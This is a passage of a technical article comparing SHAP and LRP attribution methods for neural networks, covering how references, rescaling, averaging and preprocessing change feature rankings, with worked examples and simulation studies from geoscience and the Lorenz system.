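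Positive biases cause a further problem when the denominator leaves them out. If the bias in the linear example were +5 instead of −5, the logit would be 12.5, and the features that contribute 5.5 and 2 would get 9.17 and 3.33. The extra 5 comes from a constant that is the same for every input. Montavon and colleagues recommend training networks with zero or negative biases, which avoids this problem but doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

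### What rescaling can repair

The examples contain four separate causes of mismatch: the reference, the output explained, the rule for dividing credit, and the treatment of the bias. An obvious repair is to divide each explanation by its own sum, so that the attributions become shares of 1. For the linear classifier at (11, 1) this gives:

| Explanation | Attributions | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, logit | 0.5, 2 | 0.20, 0.80 |
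| SHAP, probability | 0.083, 0.341 | 0.195, 0.805 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 5.5, 2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 1.83, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| LRP-0, probability, bias in the denominator | 2.03, 0.74 | 0.73, 0.27 |

Rescaling removes any difference that is only a common factor. It makes the three LRP rows identical and brings the two SHAP rows close together. The SHAP rows still differ slightly because the sigmoid compresses the two features' contributions by different amounts, and the gap can grow with larger logits. In the network with two hidden neurons, rescaling also doesn't remove the difference between the two conventions for treating the bias, which give shares of 0.5 and 0.5 under one and 0.33 and 0.67 under the other.

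Rescaling does not change the reference, so SHAP and LRP still rank the features in opposite orders. They differ by an addition of 5 to one feature, which multiplication cannot undo. The reference has to change before the calculation, either by giving SHAP a reference of zero or by centring the inputs for LRP.

Rescaling doesn't remove the differences caused by the choice of rule either. For the ReLU neuron at (3, 2), every pair of attributions already adds up to 1, so dividing by the sum changes nothing. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values instead gives pairs that still differ, with 0.67 and −0.33 for SHAP, 0.6 and −0.4 for LRP-0, and 1 and 0 for the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

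Dividing by the sum can also produce misleading shares. At (11, −1) the linear classifier's logit is −1.5, and the SHAP values are 0.5 and −2. Divided by −1.5, they become −0.33 and 1.33, so $x_1$, which raised the logit, now has a negative share. At (14, −1) the SHAP values are 2 and −2, so their sum is zero and the shares are undefined. Very close to that point, the shares can be enormous because the sum is nearly zero. An analyst who averages shares over a dataset may therefore get a ranking that depends mostly on the few inputs where the attributions nearly cancel.

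## Turning local attributions into a global ranking

A global ranking usually appears as a bar chart with one bar per feature, sorted by length. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines the length as the feature's mean absolute attribution over all the inputs supplied:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{n=1}^{m} \bigl|\phi_i(x^{(n)})\bigr|$$

Here $\phi_i(x^{(n)})$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the $n$th of $m$ inputs. Replacing it with the relevance $R_i$ gives the same summary for LRP.

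### Why the average ignores signs

A feature that raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half can be very important, yet its attributions may cancel when averaged. If the same inputs are used as both the background data and the inputs to explain, the signed mean of the marginal SHAP values is exactly zero for every feature of every model.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $V(S)$ for the average of $v(S)$ over the explained inputs. It is the average output over all pairs of inputs, taking the features in $S$ from the first member of the pair and the rest from the second. Swapping the members gives the same average with the roles of $S$ and its complement exchanged, so $V(S) = V(\bar S)$. Now let $T$ contain every feature that is neither in $S$ nor equal to $i$. Then

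$$V(T \cup \{i\}) - V(T) = V(S) - V(S \cup \{i\})$$

The average gain from adding $i$ to $T$ is therefore the gain from adding it to $S$ with the sign reversed. The Shapley formula gives the two gains the same weight, so they cancel. (Conditional SHAP values also average to zero, because each $v(S)$ then has the same average, the mean output.)

Averaging signed SHAP values over the whole background dataset would give zero for every feature. Signed means are useful when the explained inputs are a subgroup, because they show which features push that group's outputs above or below the average. LRP relevances don't tend to cancel in this way, so the two methods can rank features differently.

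### The reversal on nine inputs

Take the logit $0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 5$ again, with the nine inputs that combine an $x_1$ of 9, 10 or 11 with an $x_2$ of −1, 0 or 1. The nine inputs also serve as SHAP's background data. In a linear model each attribution depends only on the feature's own value, so three numbers per feature cover all nine inputs:

| Feature | SHAP values | Mean absolute SHAP | LRP-0 relevances | Mean absolute relevance |
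|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.33 | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 5.00 |
| $x_2$ | −2, 0, 2 | 1.33 | −2, 0, 2 | 1.33 |

SHAP ranks $x_2$ first, while LRP-0 ranks $x_1$ first. The LRP column keeps the bias separate. At (10, 0), LRP-0 would divide by a logit of zero, so the table uses the equivalent gradient times input. Leaving the bias out of the denominator changes the LRP averages to 1.72 and 0.65, but $x_1$ still comes first.

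The 5.00 comes from the constant 5 that $x_1$ contributes at its average value. Centring $x_1$ before the calculation would remove it, and LRP-0 would then give SHAP's ranking. Adding more inputs from the same population would not remove it. For the same reason, LRP-0 may rank a temperature near the top when it is measured in kelvin and much lower when it is measured in degrees Celsius.

For a linear model, LRP averages can also be corrected by subtracting each feature's mean relevance over the whole dataset before taking absolute values. This gives 0.33 and 1.33, the same averages as SHAP. In a nonlinear network, the subtraction removes the constant part of the relevance but does not generally turn it into a SHAP value.

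SHAP's ranking, too, depends on the data as well as the network. If $x_1$ took the values 0, 10 and 20, its mean absolute SHAP value would be 3.33 and it would rank first, with no change to any weight. A bar's length depends on both how strongly the network responds to a feature and how much the feature varies in the data, so a feature that the network uses heavily gets a short bar if it is nearly constant.

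### Normalizing before or after averaging

Analysts often convert attributions to shares so that SHAP and LRP appear on one scale. Doing this after averaging divides every bar by the same number and cannot change the order. Doing it before averaging can. Suppose a method gives two features these attributions on three inputs:

| Input | Attributions | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
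| 2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Mean | 1.07, 0.53 | 0.42, 0.58 |

The first feature ranks higher by raw means because one input with large attributions outweighs the other two. Shares weight each input equally, which puts the second feature first. Raw means are suited to finding which feature moves the output most in total, while shares are suited to finding which matters most for a typical input. However, shares give an input whose attributions are all close to zero as much weight as one with large attributions.

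Whether to normalize each input's attributions before averaging matters more when comparing SHAP with LRP, because the two methods give large totals to different inputs. Raw SHAP averages depend most on inputs whose outputs are far from the base value, while raw LRP averages depend most on inputs with large logits. Normalizing first removes this difference in weighting, but SHAP attributions are still measured relative to the base value and LRP attributions relative to zero.

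Averaging ranks is a more drastic form of normalizing. In the three-input example, the second feature has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67, and the ranks would be the same if its lead on inputs 2 and 3 were tiny. Averaging ranks doesn't remove the nine-input reversal, because LRP-0 ranks $x_1$ first on all nine inputs, while SHAP ranks $x_2$ first on six and $x_1$ first on two, with a tie at (10, 0).

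### Features that matter to only some inputs

A mean also doesn't show whether a feature has a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 79 features of 14,407 Americans to predict their risk of death. When they plotted each person's SHAP values, many medical tests had long tails, so a test with a low mean could still be extremely important for a particular patient. The tails were all on the side of higher risk. An abnormal result could raise the predicted risk a great deal, but no result lowered it by nearly as much.

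SHAP's *beeswarm plot* draws one dot per input. According to its documentation, the default feature order favours broad average effects over rare large ones, and users can sort by the largest absolute value instead. That order finds features that are decisive for at least one input, but it ranks each feature by a single input, so it can be sensitive to outliers. Separate bars for subgroups are more stable, and SHAP's software can draw them for groups that the user specifies, such as men and women.

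*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduces Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which finds subgroups automatically and is designed to work with any local attribution method. GAM takes the absolute values of the attributions in each explanation and divides them by their sum. It then measures the distance between each pair of explanations by how differently they rank the features, and uses these distances to cluster the explanations around $K$ medoids. Each medoid is the explanation in its cluster with the smallest total distance to the others, and it serves as the group's global explanation.

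Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on 2,000 synthetic inputs. Feature A alone determined the class for half of them, and feature B alone for the other half. Using local attributions from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, GAM found a group of 953 inputs whose medoid had 93% of the credit on A, and another of 1,047 whose medoid had 95% on B. If every input had the same shares as its group's medoid, averaging over all the inputs would give A 47% and B 53%, which describes neither group.

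Weaknesses in the attributions carry over to the clusters. With integrated gradients in place of LIME, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, but these sizes varied greatly with the reference. With DeepLIFT, the method closest to LRP in the experiment, both the group sizes and the feature importances varied greatly with the reference. So an analyst who clusters SHAP values and LRP relevances separately may find different subgroups for the same network because of the reference alone.

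One of GAM's distance measures can also place strongly opposed explanations closer together than mildly opposed ones. It adds a penalty for every pair of features that two explanations rank in opposite orders, and the penalty is the product of both features' shares in both explanations. The distance between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) is therefore 0.058, while the distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is only 0.003. This caused no problem with two cleanly separated groups, but it could matter with more features and less distinct groups.

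Subgroups are not always needed. On a mushroom dataset, GAM with DeepLIFT split 1,000 samples into three groups, but on average eight of the ten most important features were the same across them.

### Direction and uncertainty

Taking absolute values removes the direction of an effect, and a bar chart has no error bars unless the analyst adds them. *ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply both direction and uncertainty. The method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, standardizes all the variables, and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features. The resulting table reports each feature's SHAP importance, regression coefficient and confidence interval. It also reports the regression's fidelity (the share of the output's variance that it reproduces) and how stable the coefficients are when the analyst resamples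 the inputs.

A feature can rank first in importance yet have no overall direction of effect. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean zero, $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, and the model's output is $a\,(x_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]) + c\,x_2$. A large enough $a$ puts $x_1$ first in the SHAP ranking, but its linear coefficient is zero because values equally far above and below zero have the same effect on the output.

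In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues generated 100 datasets from a known function of eight features. Two features had linear effects, and the others included one with a symmetric effect, an interacting pair, redundant features and pure noise. The table showed the correct sign for both linear effects every time. But the rank correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size averaged only 0.46, and 56% of the features selected by SHAP were not selected using the coefficients. In 7% of cases, the table showed a strong direction for features that had none.

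The other experiments used random forests on seven real datasets. The share of selected features whose interval excluded zero ranged from 64% for bike rentals to 100% for aircraft noise and power-plant output. California house prices show what a ranking can hide:

| Feature | SHAP rank | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 1 | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
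| Average occupancy | 2 | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 3 | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |

Average occupancy ranks second, but the regression shows no clear direction for it. Its stability score was 0.15, where 1 means that resampling leaves the coefficient unchanged, while the other two features scored at least 0.98. The ranking in the bar chart does not show that fuller houses are cheaper.

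The intervals in the table measure uncertainty in the regression, not in the ranking. Kim and colleagues resample the inputs after choosing the features and do not retrain the forest, so the intervals leave out the chance that another sample or training run would produce a different top five. They acknowledge that the intervals do not account for the selection step. The intervals can also be unreliable for the regression coefficients. In a test with known target coefficients, they covered the target at least 97% of the time for six datasets but only 75% of the time for California housing. A simpler way to check whether second and third place are really distinct is to resample the inputs and recalculate the mean absolute attributions. This check works for both SHAP and LRP.

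### Reliance and predictive performance

A network can rely on a feature that makes its predictions worse. Neither SHAP nor LRP can detect this from the output alone, since neither uses the correct answers. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) does use them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, apply the Shapley formula to the model's performance over a whole dataset instead of its output for one input:

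$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss (a measure of error), $f_\varnothing$ is the model's mean prediction, and $f_S$ is its average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The value of a subset is how much knowing its features reduces the average loss. The scores equal the average SHAP values of the loss, with signs chosen so that a positive score means a useful feature.

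The nine inputs show how SAGE differs from a bar chart. Suppose the linear model is a regression with squared error and its outputs are exactly right. SAGE then gives 0.17 to $x_1$ and 2.67 to $x_2$. SHAP ranks them in the same order, but the SAGE ratio is 16 instead of 4 because the loss squares the errors. Now suppose the correct answer is $2x_2$, so the model's use of $x_1$ only adds error. The SAGE score for $x_1$ becomes −0.17, and that for $x_2$ remains 2.67. The mean absolute SHAP values stay at 0.33 and 1.33, and the LRP averages at 5.00 and 1.33, because neither the model nor the inputs have changed.

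Covert and colleagues describe mean absolute SHAP as a heuristic with no direct relation to performance. They trained new models on thousands of feature subsets and checked how well each subset's total SAGE score tracked the new model's loss. The correlation was 0.99 for a bank-marketing dataset but only 0.49 for handwritten digits. On all five datasets, a permutation test, which shuffles one feature and measures the drop in performance, had a correlation within 0.004 of SAGE's. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP, so it doesn't show how much worse a ranking based on that measure would be.

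Explaining the loss is especially useful for finding faults. Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a hospital's records. The swap did not visibly change the overall error of a model that predicted the length of operations, but the SHAP values of the loss for one of the rooms changed clearly at that point.

SAGE has the same problem with absent features as SHAP. Its definition uses conditional averages, but the software samples from the marginal distribution. SAGE scores also don't automatically show which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley conditions fail to produce a good subset of features.

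### Dropping a feature with a small score

A common use of a SHAP bar chart is to discard the features at the bottom. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can go wrong even when the score is exactly zero. Their example is a function on a ring-shaped set of points, but four data points are enough. In this table of a function's outputs, bold marks the combinations that occur in the data, each equally often:

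| | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | **−1** | −9 | 15 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | **1** | **1** | −7 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | −1 | 7 | **−1** |

In the data, $x_1$ alone determines the output, which is 1 when $x_1$ is 2 and −1 otherwise. Yet its marginal SHAP value is zero at all four points. At (2, 1), for example, the base value is 0. Knowing only $x_1$ gives an average output of (1 + 1 + 1 − 7)/4 = −1, and knowing only $x_2$ gives 0. So $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second:

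$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(-1 - 0) + (1 - 0)\bigr] = 0$$

All the credit goes to $x_2$. If the analyst dropped $x_1$, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) would become identical, even though their outputs are −1 and 1.

The cancellation depends on combinations that never occur, such as (2, 3). Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating SHAP values, so that these combinations appear among the explained inputs as well as in the background. For the function above, the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ then rises from 0 to 1.5. They prove that if a feature scores zero over the shuffled distribution, the function can do without it.

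Suppose a model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by less than $d^2\epsilon$ in mean squared error. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if it approximates the exact SHAP values poorly.

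The bound is too loose to be useful for most bar charts. With 10 features and a score of 0.001, it allows a mean squared difference of 0.1, or a root-mean-square difference of about 0.32 in the output. With 100 features and a score of 0.0001, it allows a mean squared difference of 1, which guarantees nothing, since always predicting 0.5 for an output between 0 and 1 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The average is also taken over shuffled inputs, most of which may be unrealistic.

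The counterexamples are contrived (Bhattacharjee and colleagues found theirs by linear programming) and don't show that trained networks often hide features in this way. But training does little to constrain a network's outputs for feature combinations absent from the training data, so a zero bar is a reason to test removing the feature, but the test is still needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend other methods as a first choice for eliminating features.

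LRP-0 has a simpler version of the problem. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ outputs 0 at $x = -1$ and 1 at $x = 2$. Because the network is flat at both points, LRP-0 with the bias in the denominators gives $x$ no relevance at either. If the data contain only these two values, $x$ has a mean absolute relevance of zero but a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5. Shuffling cannot help here because the data have only one column.

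### How many inputs an average needs

A global score calculated from a sample is an estimate, and its error depends on the range of the attributions. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive such ranges for two LRP rules. They start the backward pass with output weights that add up to 1, not with the logit. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, every relevance then lies between 0 and 1. With a positive $\beta$ and $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, a network of $n$ layers has the range

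$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1}$$

The size of the network's weights doesn't appear in either range, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients grows with the weights of every layer. LRP-gamma has a bound of the same kind if $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and large enough that, at every neuron with any positive contributions, the negative contributions add up to less than $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the positive ones in absolute value.

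Hoeffding's inequality turns a range $r$ into a sample size. To keep the error of an average below $t$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to average

$$m = \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

independent explanations. For $\beta = 0$, an error of at most 0.05 and a probability of 95%, this gives $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.0025) \approx 737.8$, so 738 explanations. For $\beta = 1$ in a network with three layers, the range is 48 and the requirement rises to about 1.7 million. This is a worst case, and real relevances are usually spread far less widely.

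The calculation covers one feature. Covering 100 features at once requires dividing $\delta$ by 100, which raises the number of explanations needed from 738 to 1,659. An error of 0.05 is still too large to be useful, because with $\beta = 0$ the relevances add up to 1 and the average feature scores 0.01. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 4.1 million explanations. In practice, the observed spread of the attributions gives a more useful error estimate than the bound does.

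Binder and colleagues average over variants of a single image, which they create by adding noise or changing the colours. They tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 25, 50 or 100 variants per photograph, and measured the distance between two independent averages for the same photograph. The distance for raw squared gradients was often hundreds or thousands of times larger than for LRP, but much of this is a difference in scale. After rescaling the averages to the same length, the gradient distance was 2.1 to 5.1 times that of LRP with $\beta = 0$. For LRP-gamma on a Swin transformer, however, the LRP averages differed more than the gradient averages in every comparison. Binder and colleagues did not check whether their condition on $\gamma$ held.

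The same formula can apply to a global ranking, because Hoeffding's inequality is not limited to variants of one image, but three conditions must hold. First, the inputs must be independent draws from the population the ranking is meant to describe. Ten scans of one patient or a run of consecutive hours from a weather station are not independent. Second, the network must be fixed before the sample is drawn, so the sample cannot come from the training data. Third, the range must hold for every input in the population. If LRP starts from the logit, as it normally does, the range grows in proportion to the largest logit, so it again depends on the weights.

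When the network's output is a probability and the background is fixed, no SHAP value can exceed 1 in absolute value. Mean absolute SHAP therefore needs no more inputs than LRP with $\beta = 0$, and the same 738 explanations are enough for an error of 0.05 in one feature's score.

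## A simulated regression with known effects

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a network trained on real data, so SHAP and LRP can't be checked against them. Koenen and Wright therefore generated their own data. They chose how each feature affects the target, trained networks to predict the target, and compared the attributions with the effects they had chosen.

They begin with an example of four features, one of which, $X_2$, has a mean of 2. For each method, they look at the distribution of a feature's attributions over many inputs. The distribution for $X_2$ is centred on zero with Shapley-based methods, but away from zero with methods that measure from zero. The difference is the shift of $w_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i]$ seen in the linear classifier. If $X_2$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and has a positive weight, its attribution is positive for 50% of inputs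 with Shapley-based methods and for 98% with methods that measure from zero.

### Correlation across inputs and ranking within an input

One way to score a method is to correlate a single feature's attributions with its true effect over many inputs. Adding a constant to all the attributions, or multiplying them by a positive constant, does not change this correlation. The score is therefore unaffected by the shift in attributions between a zero reference and an average one.

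A ranking within one input has no such tolerance, because it compares different features and each feature has its own shift. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and four inputs for which $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ averages 2:

| Input | LRP-0 | Ranked first | SHAP | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 1, 1.5 | $x_2$ | 1, −0.5 | $x_1$ |
| (−1, 2.5) | −1, 2.5 | $x_2$ | −1, 0.5 | $x_1$ |
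| (0.5, 3) | 0.5, 3 | $x_2$ | 0.5, 1 | $x_2$ |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5, 1 | $x_2$ | −0.5, −1 | $x_2$ |

For each feature, the LRP and SHAP columns have a correlation of exactly 1, yet on half the inputs the two methods disagree about which feature is more important. With so few inputs, that could be chance. But if the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the methods disagree on about 49% of inputs, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

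Differences in scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a ReLU network closely fits $x_1^2 + 1.5x_2$. At (1, 1), SHAP with a zero reference gives about 1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. LRP-0 multiplies the slope by the input, which gives about 2 and 1.5. Doubling every attribution for $x_1$ leaves their correlation with the true effect at 1 but moves $x_1$ from second place to first.

Koenen and Wright trace the inconsistency of rank-based comparisons to this source. A low rank correlation between SHAP and LRP may mean that they found different patterns in the network, or only that they measured the same patterns against different baselines. Correlating each feature separately across inputs can distinguish these cases, using only the attributions already computed.

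### Scaling and encoding the inputs

The first of Koenen and Wright's three simulations concerns preprocessing, which is how the analyst scales numerical features and encodes categorical ones. In a linear model, moving the zero point only shifts the LRP attributions, so the correlation across inputs doesn't change. With a curved effect, preprocessing can change the correlation.

The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The SHAP value is the output minus its mean of 0.75, so it correlates perfectly with the true effect. LRP-0 with the bias in the denominators gives $x$ on the rising part and 0 on the flat part:

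| Zero point | LRP-0 on the rising part | LRP-0 on the flat part | Correlation with the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ($x = 0$) | $x$ | 0 | −0.2 |
| Mean ($x = 1$) | $x - 1$ | 0 | 1 |

The first row is what an analyst would get after scaling the feature to run from 0 to 1, and the second is what standardizing would give. The network's outputs are the same in both cases. Standardizing works perfectly here because the curve happens to bend at the mean, which won't usually be true. (Leaving the bias out of the denominators would also fix this network, since its only feature then receives the whole output. With several features mixed in each neuron, there is no such guarantee.)

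Encoding raises similar problems. If a yes/no feature takes the values 0 and 1, LRP-0 gives every "no" a relevance of zero, even if the "no" matters a lot compared with the average case. Coding the feature as −1 and 1 removes that asymmetry.

Numbering several categories 1, 2, 3 is riskier. The training data contain no values between the whole numbers, so they don't determine the network's slope at those numbers. LRP-0 multiplies that slope by an arbitrary label, while SHAP with real background rows swaps one category for another and never uses the slope. Splitting the feature into one column per category avoids the arbitrary numbers, but the analyst then has to add up the columns' attributions before comparing that feature with others.

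### Curved effects

The second simulation varied the strength of the effects and included non-linear ones. LRP-0 and the alpha-beta rule did badly on the non-linear effects, even though the score, a correlation across inputs, ignored shift and scale. This is probably the most useful result for anyone comparing LRP with SHAP. If the methods differed only in their reference, the correlation would have removed the difference.

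The flat-topped curve shows how this can happen with LRP-0. The alpha-beta rule has another problem, which affects even linear models. In the model $x_1 + x_2$, the true effect of $x_1$ is the same at (1, 1) and (1, −0.5). With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, however, the rule assigns $x_1$ a relevance of 1 at the first point and only 0.5 at the second, because the output being distributed falls from 2 to 0.5.

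LRP-0 performed much better in an earlier test by Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They simulated a million maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. The target was a sum of functions, one per grid point, each made of straight segments joined at five breakpoints. A ReLU network with six hidden layers explained 99% of the target's variance in 100,000 test maps, while a linear regression explained 65%. Over those maps, the average correlation between the LRP-0 attributions and the true ones was about 0.8. Integrated gradients and a method that set one grid point at a time to zero did equally well.

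Three features of this test help to explain the difference:

- Mamalakis and colleagues correlated across the grid points of one map, not across inputs for one feature. The temperatures were deviations from an average of zero, so the zero reference was also the mean and the usual shift did no damage.
- Every function passed through zero at a breakpoint. On the segments next to that point, the slope times the input is exactly the true effect. With the other four breakpoints at random quantiles, this covers about 39% of all values, which makes the benchmark rather kind to LRP-0.
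- The score of 0.8 was close to the best available. Integrated gradients and setting one grid point to zero would both recover the true effects exactly if the network had learned the function exactly. Their missing 0.2 must therefore come almost entirely from the network.

SHAP and LRP explain the network, which may not have learned every weak effect built into the simulated data. A network that reproduces 99% of the variance can entirely miss an independent feature that accounts for the remaining 1%. With 458 grid points, each accounts for only 0.2% of the variance on average, so the network could miss many of them. A poor score on a weak effect may therefore come from an error in the network rather than in the attribution method.

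The rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ did worse in this test too. It gave all the attributions the same sign as the prediction, and in one map it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic had lowered it. Its attributions correlated better with the absolute size of the true effects than with the positive effects alone, so they showed which regions were influential but not the direction of their effects. When Mamalakis and colleagues applied the rule to a linear model, however, it highlighted only features with positive contributions.

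One hidden layer is enough to produce the error. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)$ outputs 2 at (1, 1), and $x_1$ lowers that output by 1. The rule passes relevance only through the first neuron, because only that neuron raises the output, and it gives $x_1$ a relevance of 0.5.

### Gradients and the detection of important features

Koenen and Wright's third simulation tested whether each method could identify the important features. Plain gradients did this well, although they had described local effects badly.

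The two results are compatible. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its weight, which is the same for every input. It therefore can't match an effect that changes from input to input, but it is an excellent guide to which features have an effect at all. For the effect $x^2$, where $x$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the gradient is $2x$. This gradient is uncorrelated with the effect because $x$ and $-x$ have the same effect but opposite gradients. Its average absolute value is still about 1.6, compared with zero for an irrelevant feature.

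Gradients also have an advantage over LRP-0 here because they aren't multiplied by the input. A pure noise feature with a tiny weight but a large average can therefore rank high under LRP-0 and low by its gradient. However, the gradient depends on the feature's units, so it ranks features fairly only if they have similar spreads, which standardizing ensures.

In the sea-temperature test, the correlation between gradients and the true attributions averaged almost zero. With a positive slope, warmer-than-average water raises the output and colder-than-average water lowers it, so the slope alone doesn't give the direction of the contribution. Mamalakis and colleagues didn't test whether gradients could find the important grid points over the whole dataset, so their result confirms only the first half of Koenen and Wright's finding.

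A method can thus be good for ranking features globally and poor for explaining single predictions, or the reverse. A study that tests only one of these uses is no basis for recommending a method for the other.

### Correlated features

Koenen and Wright's simulations had no correlated features and no interactions, and they used only dense (fully connected) networks. The lack of interactions favours SHAP. If the target is a sum of separate effects $g_i(x_i)$, the result for linear models carries over, and the marginal SHAP value of a network that has learned the sum exactly is

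$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

This is the true effect minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation across inputs, so exact SHAP must score 1, apart from the network's own errors. The simulations can show that LRP departs from this standard, but they can't test how well SHAP divides an effect that two features produce jointly, because such an effect has no single true attribution.

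Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, used the sea-temperature benchmark with nine levels of correlation between grid points and four training set sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all. They then compared KernelSHAP with the gradient times the input, which in these ReLU networks is the same as LRP-0. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 evaluations per map to give stable results for the 460 grid points, and was unstable with 5,000.

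Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the true attributions. With 1,000 training maps, agreement rose at first. Krell and colleagues suspect that smoother maps made the task easier. But the spread widened sharply from the sixth level of correlation onwards, with some explanations very close to the truth and others far from it. With a million training maps, the attributions matched the truth closely at every level.

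Krell and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned different functions and that the attribution methods had not become less accurate. They cite two measures of how well attributions predict the effect of replacing grid points, both of which stayed roughly flat as correlation grew. These measures are not a strong check, because replacing grid points without regard to their neighbours gives the network unrealistic maps. It is more convincing that the same methods, at the same level of correlation, gave good attributions once the networks were trained on enough data.

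SHAP and the gradient times the input responded to correlation in much the same way. The data averaged zero, so neither was shifted relative to the other, and the effects were again separate. Under those conditions, agreement between SHAP and LRP-0 would not show that the network had learned the right function. Agreement between networks was more informative. The more closely the attributions from the ten networks matched each other, the more closely they tended to match the truth. An analyst can check this agreement without knowing the true effects by retraining a network several times. Explaining blocks of neighbouring grid points instead of single ones made the attributions vary much less.

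### The Lorenz system

The August 2026 study by Higgs and colleagues adds interactions. The Lorenz system's three variables change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Because of the products $xz$ and $xy$, the effect of one variable depends on another. The network forecast all three variables 0.25 time units ahead and reproduced 99.99% of their variance in the test data.

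Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods: plain gradients, the gradient times the input, LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma, LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values. Three inputs have only eight subsets, so they did not need KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP. They used the equations to calculate three physical references, without claiming to have one set of true attributions. The references are the slope of the true forecast, the slope times the state, and the slope averaged along a path from the mean state.

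The methods fell into three groups, each matching one of these references. Plain gradients matched the slope. The gradient times the input and the LRP rules matched the slope times the state. Integrated gradients and Shapley values matched the averaged slope. For LRP and the Shapley group, the sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference, excluding the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Their correlations with each other's reference were only 0.19 to 0.33.

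The network took standardized inputs, so zero was the mean state for LRP, and Higgs and colleagues also gave SHAP the mean state as its reference. That leaves the difference between a slope at one point and an average over larger changes to explain this gap. For the product $xy$, gradient times input attributes $xy$ to each variable, while SHAP with a zero reference attributes half of that to each. Both give a linear term the same attribution. An output that combines products with linear terms can therefore have different rankings under the two methods even when they share a reference. This supports Koenen and Wright's result on non-linear effects, in a system where the effects are not separate.

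The choice of measure also affects how different the methods look. LRP and Shapley attributions matched the sign of their own reference 90% to 100% of the time, and still matched the sign of the other's reference 65% to 76% of the time. The correlation between plain gradients and the LRP group was close to zero (−0.08 to 0.02) for signed values, but as high as 0.35 for absolute values. A bar chart of mean absolute attributions can therefore make methods look more alike than they are.

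The choice of reference still affected SHAP's results. When Higgs and colleagues replaced the mean state with a background of real states close to the one being explained, the pattern of importance resembled that of plain gradients, because SHAP was then measuring the effect of small changes, which is roughly what a gradient measures.

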